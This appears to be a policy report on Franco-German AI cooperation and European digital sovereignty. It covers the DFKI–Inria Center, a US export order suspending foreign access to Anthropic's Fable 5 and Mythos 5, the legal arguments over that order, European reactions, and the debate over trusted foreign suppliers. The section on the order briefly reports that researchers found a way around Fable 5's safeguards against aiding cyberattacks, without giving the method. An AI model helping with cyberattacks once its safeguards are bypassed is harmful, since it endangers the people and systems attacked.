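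DFKI and Inria signed their first general agreement on AI, a memorandum of understanding, in Saarbrücken on 22 January 2020. More than 80 people had attended a workshop in Nancy over the previous two days. According to DFKI (2020), a steering committee of managers from both institutes was to choose the joint projects. The two sides named seven topics, including the explanation and certification of AI systems, medicine, language barriers and better hardware. DFKI's *VivaTech 2024* (2024) reports that they extended the partnership in 2024 for three years, which would take it to 2027.

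The institutes also signed an agreement in 2024 to help start-ups from each country enter the other's market. Separately, DFKI agreed to work on trustworthy AI with SystemX, a French technology research institute, partly with the EU's AI Act in mind.

DFKI's overview of the cooperation lists nine joint projects, on subjects including farm robots, supply chains and the diagnosis of psychiatric disorders. FAIRe develops AI for small devices with little memory and computing power. RoGSiLT builds collections of sign-language videos with matching texts, because translation programs have too few examples to learn from. None of the nine projects aims to train a large general-purpose model.

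The ENGAGE project aims to generate training data for neural networks by simulation, as it is needed. Neural networks usually need a great many examples, and in some fields real ones are expensive, ethically problematic or don't exist yet because scientists have predicted a phenomenon but never observed it. The researchers are also working on computing systems suited to this approach. DFKI's *The Faster Way to a New Neural Network* (2022) reports that the project started in April 2022 with funding from the German education and research ministry. DFKI's overview does not give the amount or the results.

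NEARBY concerns brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through electrical signals that electrodes pick up from the scalp. These signals differ between people and change from day to day, so users have to recalibrate the system often. The usual electrodes also need gel. The researchers recorded brain signals over longer periods to study this variation and planned an open database of the recordings. The long-term goal is an interface with dry electrodes that works all day without recalibration.

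The two institutes showed interfaces for use outside the laboratory at VivaTech in 2023, as the science news service idw (2023) announced. They returned in June 2026, as NEARBY was ending, and DFKI promised visitors a presentation of "the current state of research". That suggests useful scientific work but not a finished product. DFKI's descriptions don't give accuracy figures or the size of the database, so outsiders can't judge from them how close the team came to its goal.

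### Franco-German money without the Center

The German and French governments have funded joint AI research for years through calls for proposals, in which teams compete for grants. BMFTR and MESR report that two calls in 2020 and 2022 supported 29 projects with about €25 million, an average of less than €900,000 each. They do not break the sum down by institute.

Another call, launched in February 2021, funded larger projects on risk prevention, crisis management and resilience. The French AI news site ActuIA reports that 119 partners submitted 25 proposals and that five winners shared €17.5 million. One winner, AIOLOS, combines many sources of data to detect disease outbreaks early and predict how they will spread. Its partners include the German research organisation Fraunhofer and the French vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur. Fraunhofer is also a partner in another winner, GreenBotAI, which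 aims to halve the energy that industrial robots use.

Neither DFKI nor Inria is a partner in the four winning projects that ActuIA describes. Companies and laboratories from the two countries can therefore form large joint projects without either institute or a permanent center. The call also shows that the Center will have to compete for industrial partners with organizations such as Fraunhofer, which has nearly 32,000 employees and whose business is contract research.

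### What industry asked for in April 2026

Inria also works with Fraunhofer on a Franco-German dialogue between companies and researchers on industrial AI, which the French embassy in Berlin started in January 2025. The two led it with Institut Mines-Télécom (IMT), a group of French engineering schools. DFKI was not one of the leaders. More than 100 industry representatives took part in workshops, and the three organisations gave the results to the French and German economics ministries on 17 April 2026, two months before the Center's founding. According to IMT's *Franco-German AI Executives' Dialogue* (2026), the proposals should feed into a planned Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) on AI, a large cross-border project that EU governments may subsidise under special state-aid rules.

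The resulting report, *French-German Executive's Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry* (Fraunhofer, Inria and IMT, 2026), has chapters on digital infrastructure, sovereignty and regulation, health, manufacturing, media, energy and agriculture. The participants complained that Europe had no definition of sovereignty that companies could use. They wanted one for each layer of technology, from hardware to services, and an independent EU authority to give a "stamp of approval" to products that met it. Thomas Courbe, who received the report for France, headed the directorate that was then helping to write the joint paper. The joint paper gave a general definition in June, but it does not set separate requirements for each layer or provide for an authority to certify products.

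Money and data were the other main concerns. Telecom and cloud companies could not yet see a business case for building large-scale AI infrastructure, and the participants worried that sovereign products would cost more than foreign ones. European factories, power grids and vehicles produce huge amounts of data, but the owners keep this data private for competitive or legal reasons. Fraunhofer, Inria and IMT propose a framework under which developers could train models on such data and pay the companies that supplied it.

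The chapter on health is the most relevant to the Center because it describes almost the same problem that the Project Factory is supposed to solve. Many promising medical algorithms never reach patients, and the participants proposed that teams from research organisations and hospitals take AI from the laboratory to routine care in months. But they also found obstacles that better prototypes can't remove. Certification is slow, and French and German hospitals earn much of their income from the treatments they perform, so a program that prevents an admission may cost the hospital money. Hospitals might therefore have no reason to buy even an excellent diagnostic program from the Center.

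### What a permanent organisation could add

The founders argue that separate projects are not enough. Sportisse wants a joint long-term roadmap and a way to draw on the research clusters around both institutes, and Krüger considers the Center a step beyond "mere declarations of intent". Some evidence supports them. After five years of joint calls, BMFTR and MESR wrote in 2025 that the results of their projects needed to be better publicized and used. They promised regular coordination between researchers and a process for choosing common priorities, which suggests that the existing arrangements had not provided enough of either.

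Software also needs maintenance after a grant ends. Inria has helped maintain scikit-learn for almost two decades, which a three-year project could not have done. A permanent Center could similarly keep a few engineers maintaining the results of NEARBY or RoGSiLT. But Inria did this without a binational center, so the example is a stronger argument for long-term funding than for a new organisation.

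The main doubt about the Center is that it may just be a new name for work DFKI and Inria were already doing. Summer schools are the clearest example. DFKI's *IDESSAI 2022* (2022) announced the two institutes' second joint school, after an online one in 2021, and the 2024 extension listed joint summer schools again. Other organisations also run Franco-German summer schools. The German network AI Grid and a Sorbonne research cluster hosted one in Paris in July 2026, attended by 28 young researchers, according to AI Grid's *Franco-German Summer School brings young AI researchers together in Paris* (2026).

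| Part of the Center | What existed before June 2026 | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Nine projects and a steering committee | The Project Factory, to turn results into prototypes |
| Company access | Joint projects with companies, the industry dialogue, the start-up agreement | A permanent point of entry, on unknown terms |
| Summer schools | Joint schools in 2021 and 2022 | Nothing apparent |
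| Exchange of researchers | Mixed project teams, university exchange programs | Career paths across both institutes |
| Policy advice | DFKI's agreement with SystemX, which partly concerned the AI Act | A joint think tank |
| Other institutes | The joint meeting of November 2025 | A chance to join the Center's projects |

Krüger's promise to go beyond declarations also resembles what he told the press in January 2020, when he said the memorandum showed the institutes were "not only talking" about cooperation but were coordinating research and defining projects. He was partly right, since nine projects followed. But those projects make it harder to present the Center as the moment when talk turned into action.

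On the evidence so far, the Center is mostly a continuation of the partnership, with a few additions that could matter. The Project Factory and the think tank would be new. Both need staff whom ordinary research grants rarely cover, so their value depends on a budget that nobody has announced. The founders' argument will look much stronger if the ministries provide that budget and a company or hospital is using one of the Factory's prototypes in two or three years.

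### Trustworthy AI and the two national safety institutes

Dorothee Bär, the German research minister, said at the signing that the Center would research secure and trustworthy AI. A month later France and Germany made a separate agreement on AI safety, and the two are easy to confuse because their vocabulary is similar.

DFKI and Inria treat trustworthy AI as a field of research. One of their topics in 2020 was how to explain and certify what AI systems do, so that a doctor, for example, can see why a program marked part of a scan as suspicious. The results might go into a paper, a technical standard or a product.

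The July agreement concerns two state bodies, the French institute INESIA and its new German counterpart, DE-AISI. AI safety institutes typically test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and advise their governments on the risks. The two institutes remain separate, but the Franco-German Ministerial Council agreed that they would share best practices, knowledge and expertise. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* adds that they will cooperate with the two countries' ministries, and MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that the partnership should complement existing EU and UN frameworks. Germany has made a similar arrangement with Britain's AI Security Institute, in a statement published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, so the agreement with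 France looks like part of DE-AISI's effort to find partners.

The Center and the safety institutes overlap somewhat in personnel and subject matter, because Inria is one of the bodies that make up INESIA, and the institutes could use testing methods that the Center develops. But a good reason to keep them separate is that the Center wants to help companies bring AI products to market, while a safety institute has to be free to report that a product is dangerous.

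## The US order on Anthropic's models and its part in the announcements

The joint paper and the Center were both well under way before the US order was issued. Because the order was in force throughout VivaTech, they were easy to mistake for Europe's response to it. The order did change how ministers talked about sovereignty that week.

### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending software against attacks. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

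Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington (11:21 p.m. in Paris). From then on, Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, and the government saw this as a danger to national security.

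Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, and argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The company believed the order was a misunderstanding. Administration officials blamed Anthropic for failing to respond seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

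The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut down both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address may show where a user is, but it doesn't show her citizenship. European customers lost Anthropic's best models but could still use its others.

Allies received no special treatment. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

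On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because it had few users and the government could approve them one by one. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to tighten the rules again.

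He withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security weaknesses, work on standards for later models and tell the government about any malicious use it found. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July. However, on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over foreign organisations' access to Mythos 5, so Washington kept some influence over who could use that model even without a license requirement.

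### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter against Anthropic, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Export controls usually work through public lists. If a type of machine tool is listed, for example, every American manufacturer needs a license to sell it to certain countries. The letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

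The department cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation on items that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

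The second ground fits the order badly. The regulation concerns particular users in particular countries, but the order required a license worldwide, so a hospital in Lyon needed the same license as a Russian intelligence agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using this regulation against every foreign person regardless of country.

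The order also affected people inside the United States. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A French engineer at Anthropic's California offices could therefore lose access to the company's own model, unless the engineer was a US citizen or lawful resident.

The most unusual part of the order was the idea that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Exports normally involve something crossing a border, such as a machine, a blueprint or a file. When a programmer in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, the model's parameters stay on the provider's servers and only an answer comes back. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as exporting access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

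BIS had taken a narrower view for years. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reasons that the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had this power. A January 2025 rule on AI, which the Trump administration had dropped, covered models' parameters but not the use of a model.

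The government could argue that access to a model is almost as good as having it, because a developer can send the model huge numbers of questions and train a new model on the answers. This practice is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of it. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes that version. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

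The comparison is good but not decisive. Copying a frontier model's abilities may be worth far more to a foreign government than reconstructing a payroll program, and American judges often defer to the executive on national security. The department could also have argued that some model answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they help someone develop an item on the export control list, but it had put the license requirement on the models, not on particular answers.

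### The lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the federal government in Washington. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed people in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. The company argued that the department had exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued, along free-speech lines, that the model and its answers are informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects from such restrictions.

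Legion dropped the case after access returned, but one of its lawyers warns in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of arbitrary disruption. The suit ended without settling whether remote use of a model is an export, so the department could try to restrict another model in the same way.

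A good legal argument would not have helped European customers much. They lost access within hours because the department had threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties. Legion went to court eleven days later, and the order ended a week after that.

### Reactions in Europe

The European Commission responded on Sunday, 14 June. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The Commission also saw the episode as another reason to strengthen European technology, but its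 immediate aim was to regain access, and it held talks with the White House about this.

Macron spoke about the order at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, the day the joint paper came out. Newsday (2026) reports that he called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we" would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch".

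At the same summit, Macron explored with other leaders and AI executives how to make the most advanced models available through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The joint paper uses the same term for foreign suppliers that Europe decides it can trust, whereas the Evian talks concerned which foreigners Washington would trust with American models. France was seeking access to those models on the same day that it was setting conditions for suppliers in Paris.

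In the French parliament, Roland Lescure called the order a "coup de tonnerre" (thunderclap). When the deputy Paul Midy asked about France's response, Lescure cited another €650 million that the prime minister had announced that morning for France 2030, the state's investment plan (Assemblée nationale, *Accès à Fable 5*). Midy compared the task to de Gaulle's 1958 decision to build a French nuclear bomb.

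Party leaders from very different camps drew a similar lesson about depending on foreign AI. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) reports that Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally wants France to speed up its support for Mistral, and that the former prime minister Édouard Philippe describes AI as infrastructure as essential as electricity. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister who was running for president, warned that a dependent nation "can be unplugged overnight". Geert Wilders, who leads the Dutch far right, wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back and called for faster work on Dutch models. Volt Europa's *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5* (2026) calls for open digital infrastructure at the European level.

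These politicians agreed that Europe was too dependent but disagreed on who should fix it. Bardella and Wilders wanted national models, while Volt and Benjamin Haddad, the French minister for Europe, wanted Europe to act. Most of them asked for models, infrastructure or investment. In their published reactions, none of them asked for a common definition of sovereignty or a binational research center, which France and Germany announced a few days later.

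### What was planned before 12 June

The best evidence that the joint paper did not originate in the order is an MLex report from 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5. *France, Germany set to unveil joint ‘European digital service’ criteria* (Newman, 2026) reported that the two countries would present a joint definition at VivaTech the following week. The French government hoped the definition would influence future EU rules. So the two governments had already chosen the place, the week and the purpose three days before Lutnick's letter.

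This fits what came earlier. The task force dated from the Berlin summit in November 2025, and most of the paper's headings resemble those Fermigier had proposed two months before the summit. The Commission had just presented its Tech Sovereignty Package and VivaTech offered a large audience, which explains the June date more simply than the order does.

There is less evidence about the Center, but it supports the same conclusion. The "powerhouse" conversation that Adopt AI advertised in November 2025 shows that the idea existed, but not that anyone had decided to found an institution. DFKI also announced the Center in its preview of VivaTech, which would settle the matter if it appeared before 12 June, but the preview is undated.

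The timing is more convincing evidence. The letter came only six days before the signing, and two of those days were a weekend. A German limited company and a French national institute could hardly have negotiated an agreement, had their lawyers check it and brought two research ministers to Paris in that time unless most of the work was already finished. DFKI itself presented the Center as the next level of an existing partnership.

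Neither the joint paper nor DFKI's founding announcement mentions the order, but this is weak evidence that the order had no influence on them. France and Germany name no foreign country or company in their paper, and they would have had diplomatic reasons to leave out a dispute with Washington. A research institute has little reason to comment on American export law when it announces a new center.

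### What ministers said that week

The main evidence connecting the order to the announcements is what ministers said. At VivaTech, Wildberger brought up the cut-off himself. "This is no longer an access debate", he said, and he described sovereignty as the ability to keep acting when rules change overnight. According to Euronews, Wildberger and Lescure then pointed to new Franco-German initiatives as the practical starting point. A listener could reasonably have concluded that the initiatives were a response to the order.

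But Wildberger used the order to show why sovereignty matters. In the remarks Euronews quotes, he doesn't claim that it led to the joint paper.

Lescure went somewhat further in parliament. In the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, he listed what France was doing in response to the order and promised announcements at VivaTech that would show what the country could do. But he did not mention the joint definition or the Center, and he described the new investment as "dans la lignée des plans précédents" (in line with earlier plans).

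Lescure also mentioned that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, would replace the American company Palantir with the French company ChapsVision. A government can hardly choose a new supplier for an intelligence agency over a weekend, so it seems that the French government took several decisions it had already been preparing and presented them together as its answer to Washington. The joint paper and the Center would fit that pattern.

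### Possible changes to the text

The order could still have changed the joint paper at the last moment. On 9 June, the paper was expected to define what counts as a "European digital service", but the published version defines digital sovereignty without specifying exactly which services are European. If the two governments broadened the subject after 12 June, the order might have been the reason.

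A more ordinary explanation may be that the news report used the first half of the task force's assignment to describe the whole. The assignment, from November 2025, included both a definition of European digital services and indicators of sovereignty. The broader framework was also complete by 16 June, when *France, Germany propose six-pillar framework for assessing EU digital sovereignty* (Tar and Newman, 2026) described all six dimensions. A new structure would have required two digital ministries, the Federal Chancellery and a French directorate general to agree on it in two working days.

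The order could more easily have prompted smaller edits to the joint paper. The paper opens with a passage headed "Urgency" and calls for protection against foreign coercion through "technological restrictions", a phrase that fits the order well. But the two governments give long-standing reasons for acting, such as critical dependencies and the small size of European digital companies. They also had a reason to mention technological restrictions long before Fable 5 was known, because Trump had threatened to restrict chip exports in August 2025. Without a draft from before 12 June, it is impossible to rule out that someone added or sharpened a sentence in the last few days.

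### Origin, urgency and publicity

The order did not cause either announcement. There is also no documented change in their timing, since the joint paper appeared in the week that MLex had reported in advance. If Lutnick had never written to Anthropic, France and Germany would very probably have published much the same definition, and DFKI and Inria would have signed their agreement.

The order's effect on urgency is harder to measure. Europeans had already worried about such a cut-off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the letter, describes the "kill switch" as a threat often invoked in recent months. After 12 June they had a real case, involving an ally's government and a product Europeans had been using that same week. This probably made it easier to argue for spending. The extra €650 million is the most concrete sign of this, but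 the French government may have planned some or all of it earlier, and neither Paris announcement came with new funds.

The order made the clearest difference to the publicity the announcements received. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, wrote on the opening day that sovereignty was always going to dominate VivaTech and now did so "with an edge". A six-page list of criteria and an agreement between two research institutes would normally interest only specialists. That week they could serve as evidence that Europe was doing something, although neither would have kept Fable 5 running for European users.

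## The case for sovereignty with trusted foreign partners

The US order made it easier to argue that Europe should buy from its own suppliers. Many governments and business associations still disagree. They consider a ministry or company sovereign if it can choose among good suppliers, set conditions for them and leave when it wants to. They think a foreign supplier that meets the conditions should be as welcome as a European one.

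### Who wants an open market

Karsten Wildberger is the best-known proponent of this view. On 9 June he told other EU ministers, "Market shares are won; they cannot simply be decreed", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States say Tech Sovereignty Package is "moving in the right direction"*. As an example, he cited two of Germany's largest cloud contracts, which were awarded to European consortia involving SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits. He said the consortia had been the most competitive on all criteria.

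The US order does not seem to have changed the minister's mind. On 1 November he said on German public television that American companies now build sovereign solutions. The journalist Beckedahl (2026), who reports the remark in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*, thinks the minister has fallen for sovereignty washing.

The internet industry association eco represents companies that sell internet services. In a 3 June statement on the EU's planned cloud law, its managing director, Alexander Rabe, said he wants the EU to understand sovereignty as "the ability to make free, informed and secure choices" (eco, 2026). A group of European technology associations took a similar position before the Berlin summit in *From Ambition to Action*, which called full independence "unrealistic and undesirable" (European Tech Organisations, 2025).

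The German chambers of commerce represent companies from every sector, most of which buy digital technology rather than sell it. *Digital and Technological Sovereignty* (2026), published by their umbrella body, DIHK, recommends diversification, open standards and more trade agreements with digital chapters. But in the long term, DIHK wants European or German solutions in particularly sensitive areas. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the Tech Sovereignty Package on the day it appeared (Bitkom, 2026), so German business is not united against it.

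American companies have the most obvious interest in an open market. AmCham Germany's *Digital Sovereignty Through Openness* (2026) demands that a supplier's country of origin never be a decisive criterion in public procurement. Employees of Salesforce and Cisco chair the committee that produced it.

The main group of governments making this case is the D9+, thirteen digitally advanced member states that include the Netherlands, Sweden, Poland and Spain but neither France nor Germany. The group's *Luxembourg Declaration* (2026) warned against a "narrow EU-only vision" nine days before the joint paper came out. It also promised to support EU companies as suppliers where they are competitive.

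That promise reflects a shift. The D9+ countries could once be counted on to resist European-only restrictions, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. By 2026, most of the former sceptics in northern Europe had joined France in looking for ways to strengthen European technology, according to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026). In *An Integrated Approach for the EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (The Netherlands, 2026), for example, the Dutch government accepts using public procurement to favor technology developed in and with Europe, but only temporarily, in a few critical areas and where other instruments fail. It says the policy must also include European partners and respect the EU's international commitments. For the most sensitive cloud services, however, it wants EU solutions to be available.

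### The argument for openness

The argument begins with the companies that use AI. If a car-parts maker in Stuttgart has to plan its production with a weaker model than its competitors in Ohio and Shenzhen use, its costs rise and theirs don't. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, argues in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* that many European services can't yet match American ones in functions or value for money, so pushing companies to buy them could make those companies less competitive. AmCham Germany adds that, according to the Draghi report, 75 percent of AI's potential value lies in applications. If so, European companies could earn most of that value by building products on other people's models, provided they can get the best ones.

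France's Health Data Hub, which stores health data on French residents, was an example of this problem. In 2023 the French data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft was technically and operationally able to run it. France has since decided to move it to a French provider, so a lack of alternatives can be temporary.

Security is part of the same argument. A provider with customers on every continent may detect a new kind of attack in Japan and block it in Germany an hour later. Bauer and Lamprecht argue in *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements* that Europeans would lose this protection if they excluded global providers. AmCham Germany also warns that keeping everything in one region leaves fewer places to fall back on after a failure. Both points are plausible, but neither source measures how much security Europe would lose.

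Supporters of openness also argue that nationality is a poor guide to risk. A buyer can check directly who holds the encryption keys, where the staff who operate a service work, and how long it would take to move the data elsewhere. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, calls for "verifiable technical security criteria" in place of rules on origin. A European headquarters doesn't guarantee immunity from foreign law either. Propp notes that the French cloud company OVHcloud acknowledges complying with the CLOUD Act, the US law on access to data that providers hold abroad. Netzwoche's *Abschottung führt auf den digitalen Holzweg* (2026) complains that a rule against all non-EU providers would also exclude Swiss ones from sensitive contracts. The claim that nationality is a poor guide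 to risk is the most disputed part of the case, because critics think buyers should also check whether a provider has a foreign owner.

Bauer and Lamprecht point out that countries whose companies are excluded would have plenty to retaliate against, because the EU exports about as much in digital and digitally enabled services as it imports. Exclusion could also breach the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, under which members, including the EU and the United States, open many public contracts to each other's companies. The agreement has a national security exception, so whether an exclusion is legal depends on how sensitive the contract is. Industry associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have asked EU governments to revise the cloud proposal in line with "non-discrimination, proportionality, and openness".

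The evidence on retaliation is mixed. Propp observed in June 2026 that the US ambassador to the EU had repeatedly criticized the EU's digital laws, but that the second Trump administration had not yet used trade retaliation on behalf of American technology companies, even after the EU fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Propp also compares the EU proposal with FedRAMP, the US government's system for approving cloud services. Foreign companies can qualify for FedRAMP's highest security level, whereas the EU's top levels would largely exclude them. Washington could use that difference to justify retaliation.

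Finally, a customer with several suppliers is safer than one that depends on a national champion. A domestic company can raise its prices, neglect its software or go bankrupt, and if the rules leave it as the only eligible bidder, its customers are locked in again. CER finds that earlier national schemes similar to the EU proposal mostly helped each large country's own providers. If the EU proposal did the same, ministries in Paris and Berlin could each depend on a single local company too small to compete with Amazon.

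### Estimates of the cost of exclusion

The most quoted estimate comes from a CCIA Europe-funded study by Bauer and Lamprecht of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. They examined a 2023 draft of an EU certification scheme for cloud services, which would have excluded non-European companies from its highest level. Their model counts the cloud capacity Europe would lose and the growth in capacity and productivity it would miss. The result depends mostly on how many sectors the rules cover.

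| Sectors covered | Annual loss of EU GDP within about two years | In euros |
|---|---|---|
| Broad range of critical sectors | 3.9% | €610 billion |
| Medium range | 2.0% | €317 billion |
| Narrow range, highly critical uses | 0.2% | €29 billion |

Small countries that import many digital services would suffer most. In the broad scenario, Luxembourg would lose 9.3 percent of its GDP and the Netherlands 5.8 percent. This may help explain why both governments have argued for openness.

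ECIPE used the largest figure in 2025 to argue against EuroStack, reasoning that the old draft was largely equivalent to aggressive "Buy European" rules. But the figure is a poor guide to the current proposals. The Commission estimates that its cloud law would exclude non-EU providers from 1 to 10 percent of government cloud contracts, so the narrow scenario is much closer, and even that may be too broad. CER expects the whole European cloud market, public and private, to reach €200 billion a year by 2028. A loss of €610 billion would be three times that. Such a loss is possible, because a factory can lose far more from an outage than it pays for its cloud service, but only if customers could find almost no substitutes.

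AmCham Germany warns that restricted access to global AI could reduce the potential economic gains by two-thirds. It cites a 2024 study by Implement Consulting Group but does not say who paid for it. The reduction applies to forecast gains, so Europe would grow less than it might have rather than become poorer than it is now.

Another popular figure comes from a later study by the same consultancy, Implement Consulting Group, which estimates that widespread use of AI could add more than €1.2 trillion to EU GDP. Google Cloud, which sells the services in question, presented the study as its own report in *Europe Must Accelerate Cloud Investment to Unlock EUR1.2 Trillion in AI-Driven Growth* (2025). The €1.2 trillion is the benefit of using AI at all, so it would be the cost of excluding American suppliers only if Europeans then stopped using AI altogether.

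The published figures come mainly from companies and associations that would lose business, and they aren't based on the rules now under discussion. They do support the more modest claim that the cost rises steeply as the exclusion of foreign providers spreads from a few sensitive uses to the wider economy.

### eco and the joint paper

eco called the joint paper "an important and fundamentally sound impetus" on the day it came out. It liked the commitment to cooperate with trustworthy international partners, and it wanted the paper's criteria to feed into common EU rules, because a cloud company that has to meet 27 national definitions of sovereignty will struggle to grow. It also asked for more data centers, faster approvals, competitive energy prices and secure conditions for investors.

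Two weeks earlier, eco had rejected "politically motivated whitelists" of trustworthy countries, which is hard to reconcile with its praise for the joint paper. If only companies from trusted partner states qualify, someone has to decide which states those are, and the result will be a whitelist even if it is never published. eco could answer that any country meeting fixed legal conditions should qualify automatically, but the joint paper's conditions are too vague for that.

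Other clauses should please this camp more. Trade agreements take precedence over the enforcement criteria, a good exit plan can make up for a foreign parent company, and Europeans are to keep access to the best technology. The paper also recommends "multi-vendor strategies", which is almost exactly what AmCham Germany asked for in May.

The headquarters criterion is the biggest threat to an American supplier, since better encryption can't change where its parent company is based. The indicators of economic value are a smaller problem because a foreign company can improve its score by hiring and buying more in Europe. The aim that critical infrastructure should rely primarily on solutions from EU countries could do more damage, depending on how many systems governments call critical. If they included every hospital and water company, a rule meant for a few sensitive systems would cover a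 large part of the market.

### If a partner changes its policy overnight

The main objection is that a trusted partner can withdraw access faster than its customers can react. Almost anyone would have counted the United States as a trusted AI partner on 11 June 2026. The next day, it ordered a cutoff that applied to its allies along with everyone else. Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, thinks the order "brands allies as adversaries". In Kerry (2026), *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, he compares the damage to that from Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance, after which European distrust lasted for years despite reforms.

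An earlier warning came in February 2025, when the US government imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The officials then lost access to Visa, Mastercard and Amazon. No one would have predicted the loss of access from technical tests of those companies' services.

Supporters of openness reply that customers should prepare for such a break without giving up foreign technology. Erik Slottner, Sweden's minister for public administration, wants data to be easier to move so that users "are not locked into a single system". AmCham Germany argues that portability and encryption already "prevent unilateral interference", and recommends using several clouds and writing security requirements into contracts.

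Encryption can stop a provider from reading a customer's files but can't keep the service running. A contract can require compensation, help with moving data and notice before a shutdown, which is useful if a supplier raises prices or goes out of business. But Anthropic stopped serving its customers within hours, and a European contract would not have prevented this, because a contract can't make an American company disobey an American order.

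A tested exit plan would have helped more. An insurer that used Fable 5 to sort claims could have kept a set of old claims with known answers and run them through a second model every few months. It would then have known on 13 June which model to switch to and how many more mistakes to expect. But moving a large database with years of custom software can take months, so its owner would need a working copy elsewhere before any order came. Maintaining that copy costs money every year, and the estimates of what exclusion would cost leave this expense out of the comparison.

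Critics of American suppliers tend to understate how well diversification worked in June. The order covered two models from one company, so a customer with an account at another American developer could keep working. But having three American suppliers does not protect a customer against an order that applies to all of them. To guard against that, a customer needs suppliers that answer to different governments.

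More broadly, Kerry proposes "managed interdependence". No country, including the United States and China, can build every part of an AI system alone, so each should decide where independence is worth the cost and cooperate on the rest. This works best when both sides have something to lose. CER doubts that they do now, because Europe sells few technologies that Americans can't do without, so a hostile administration has little reason to worry about Europe's response.

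## The case for European ownership and a European preference

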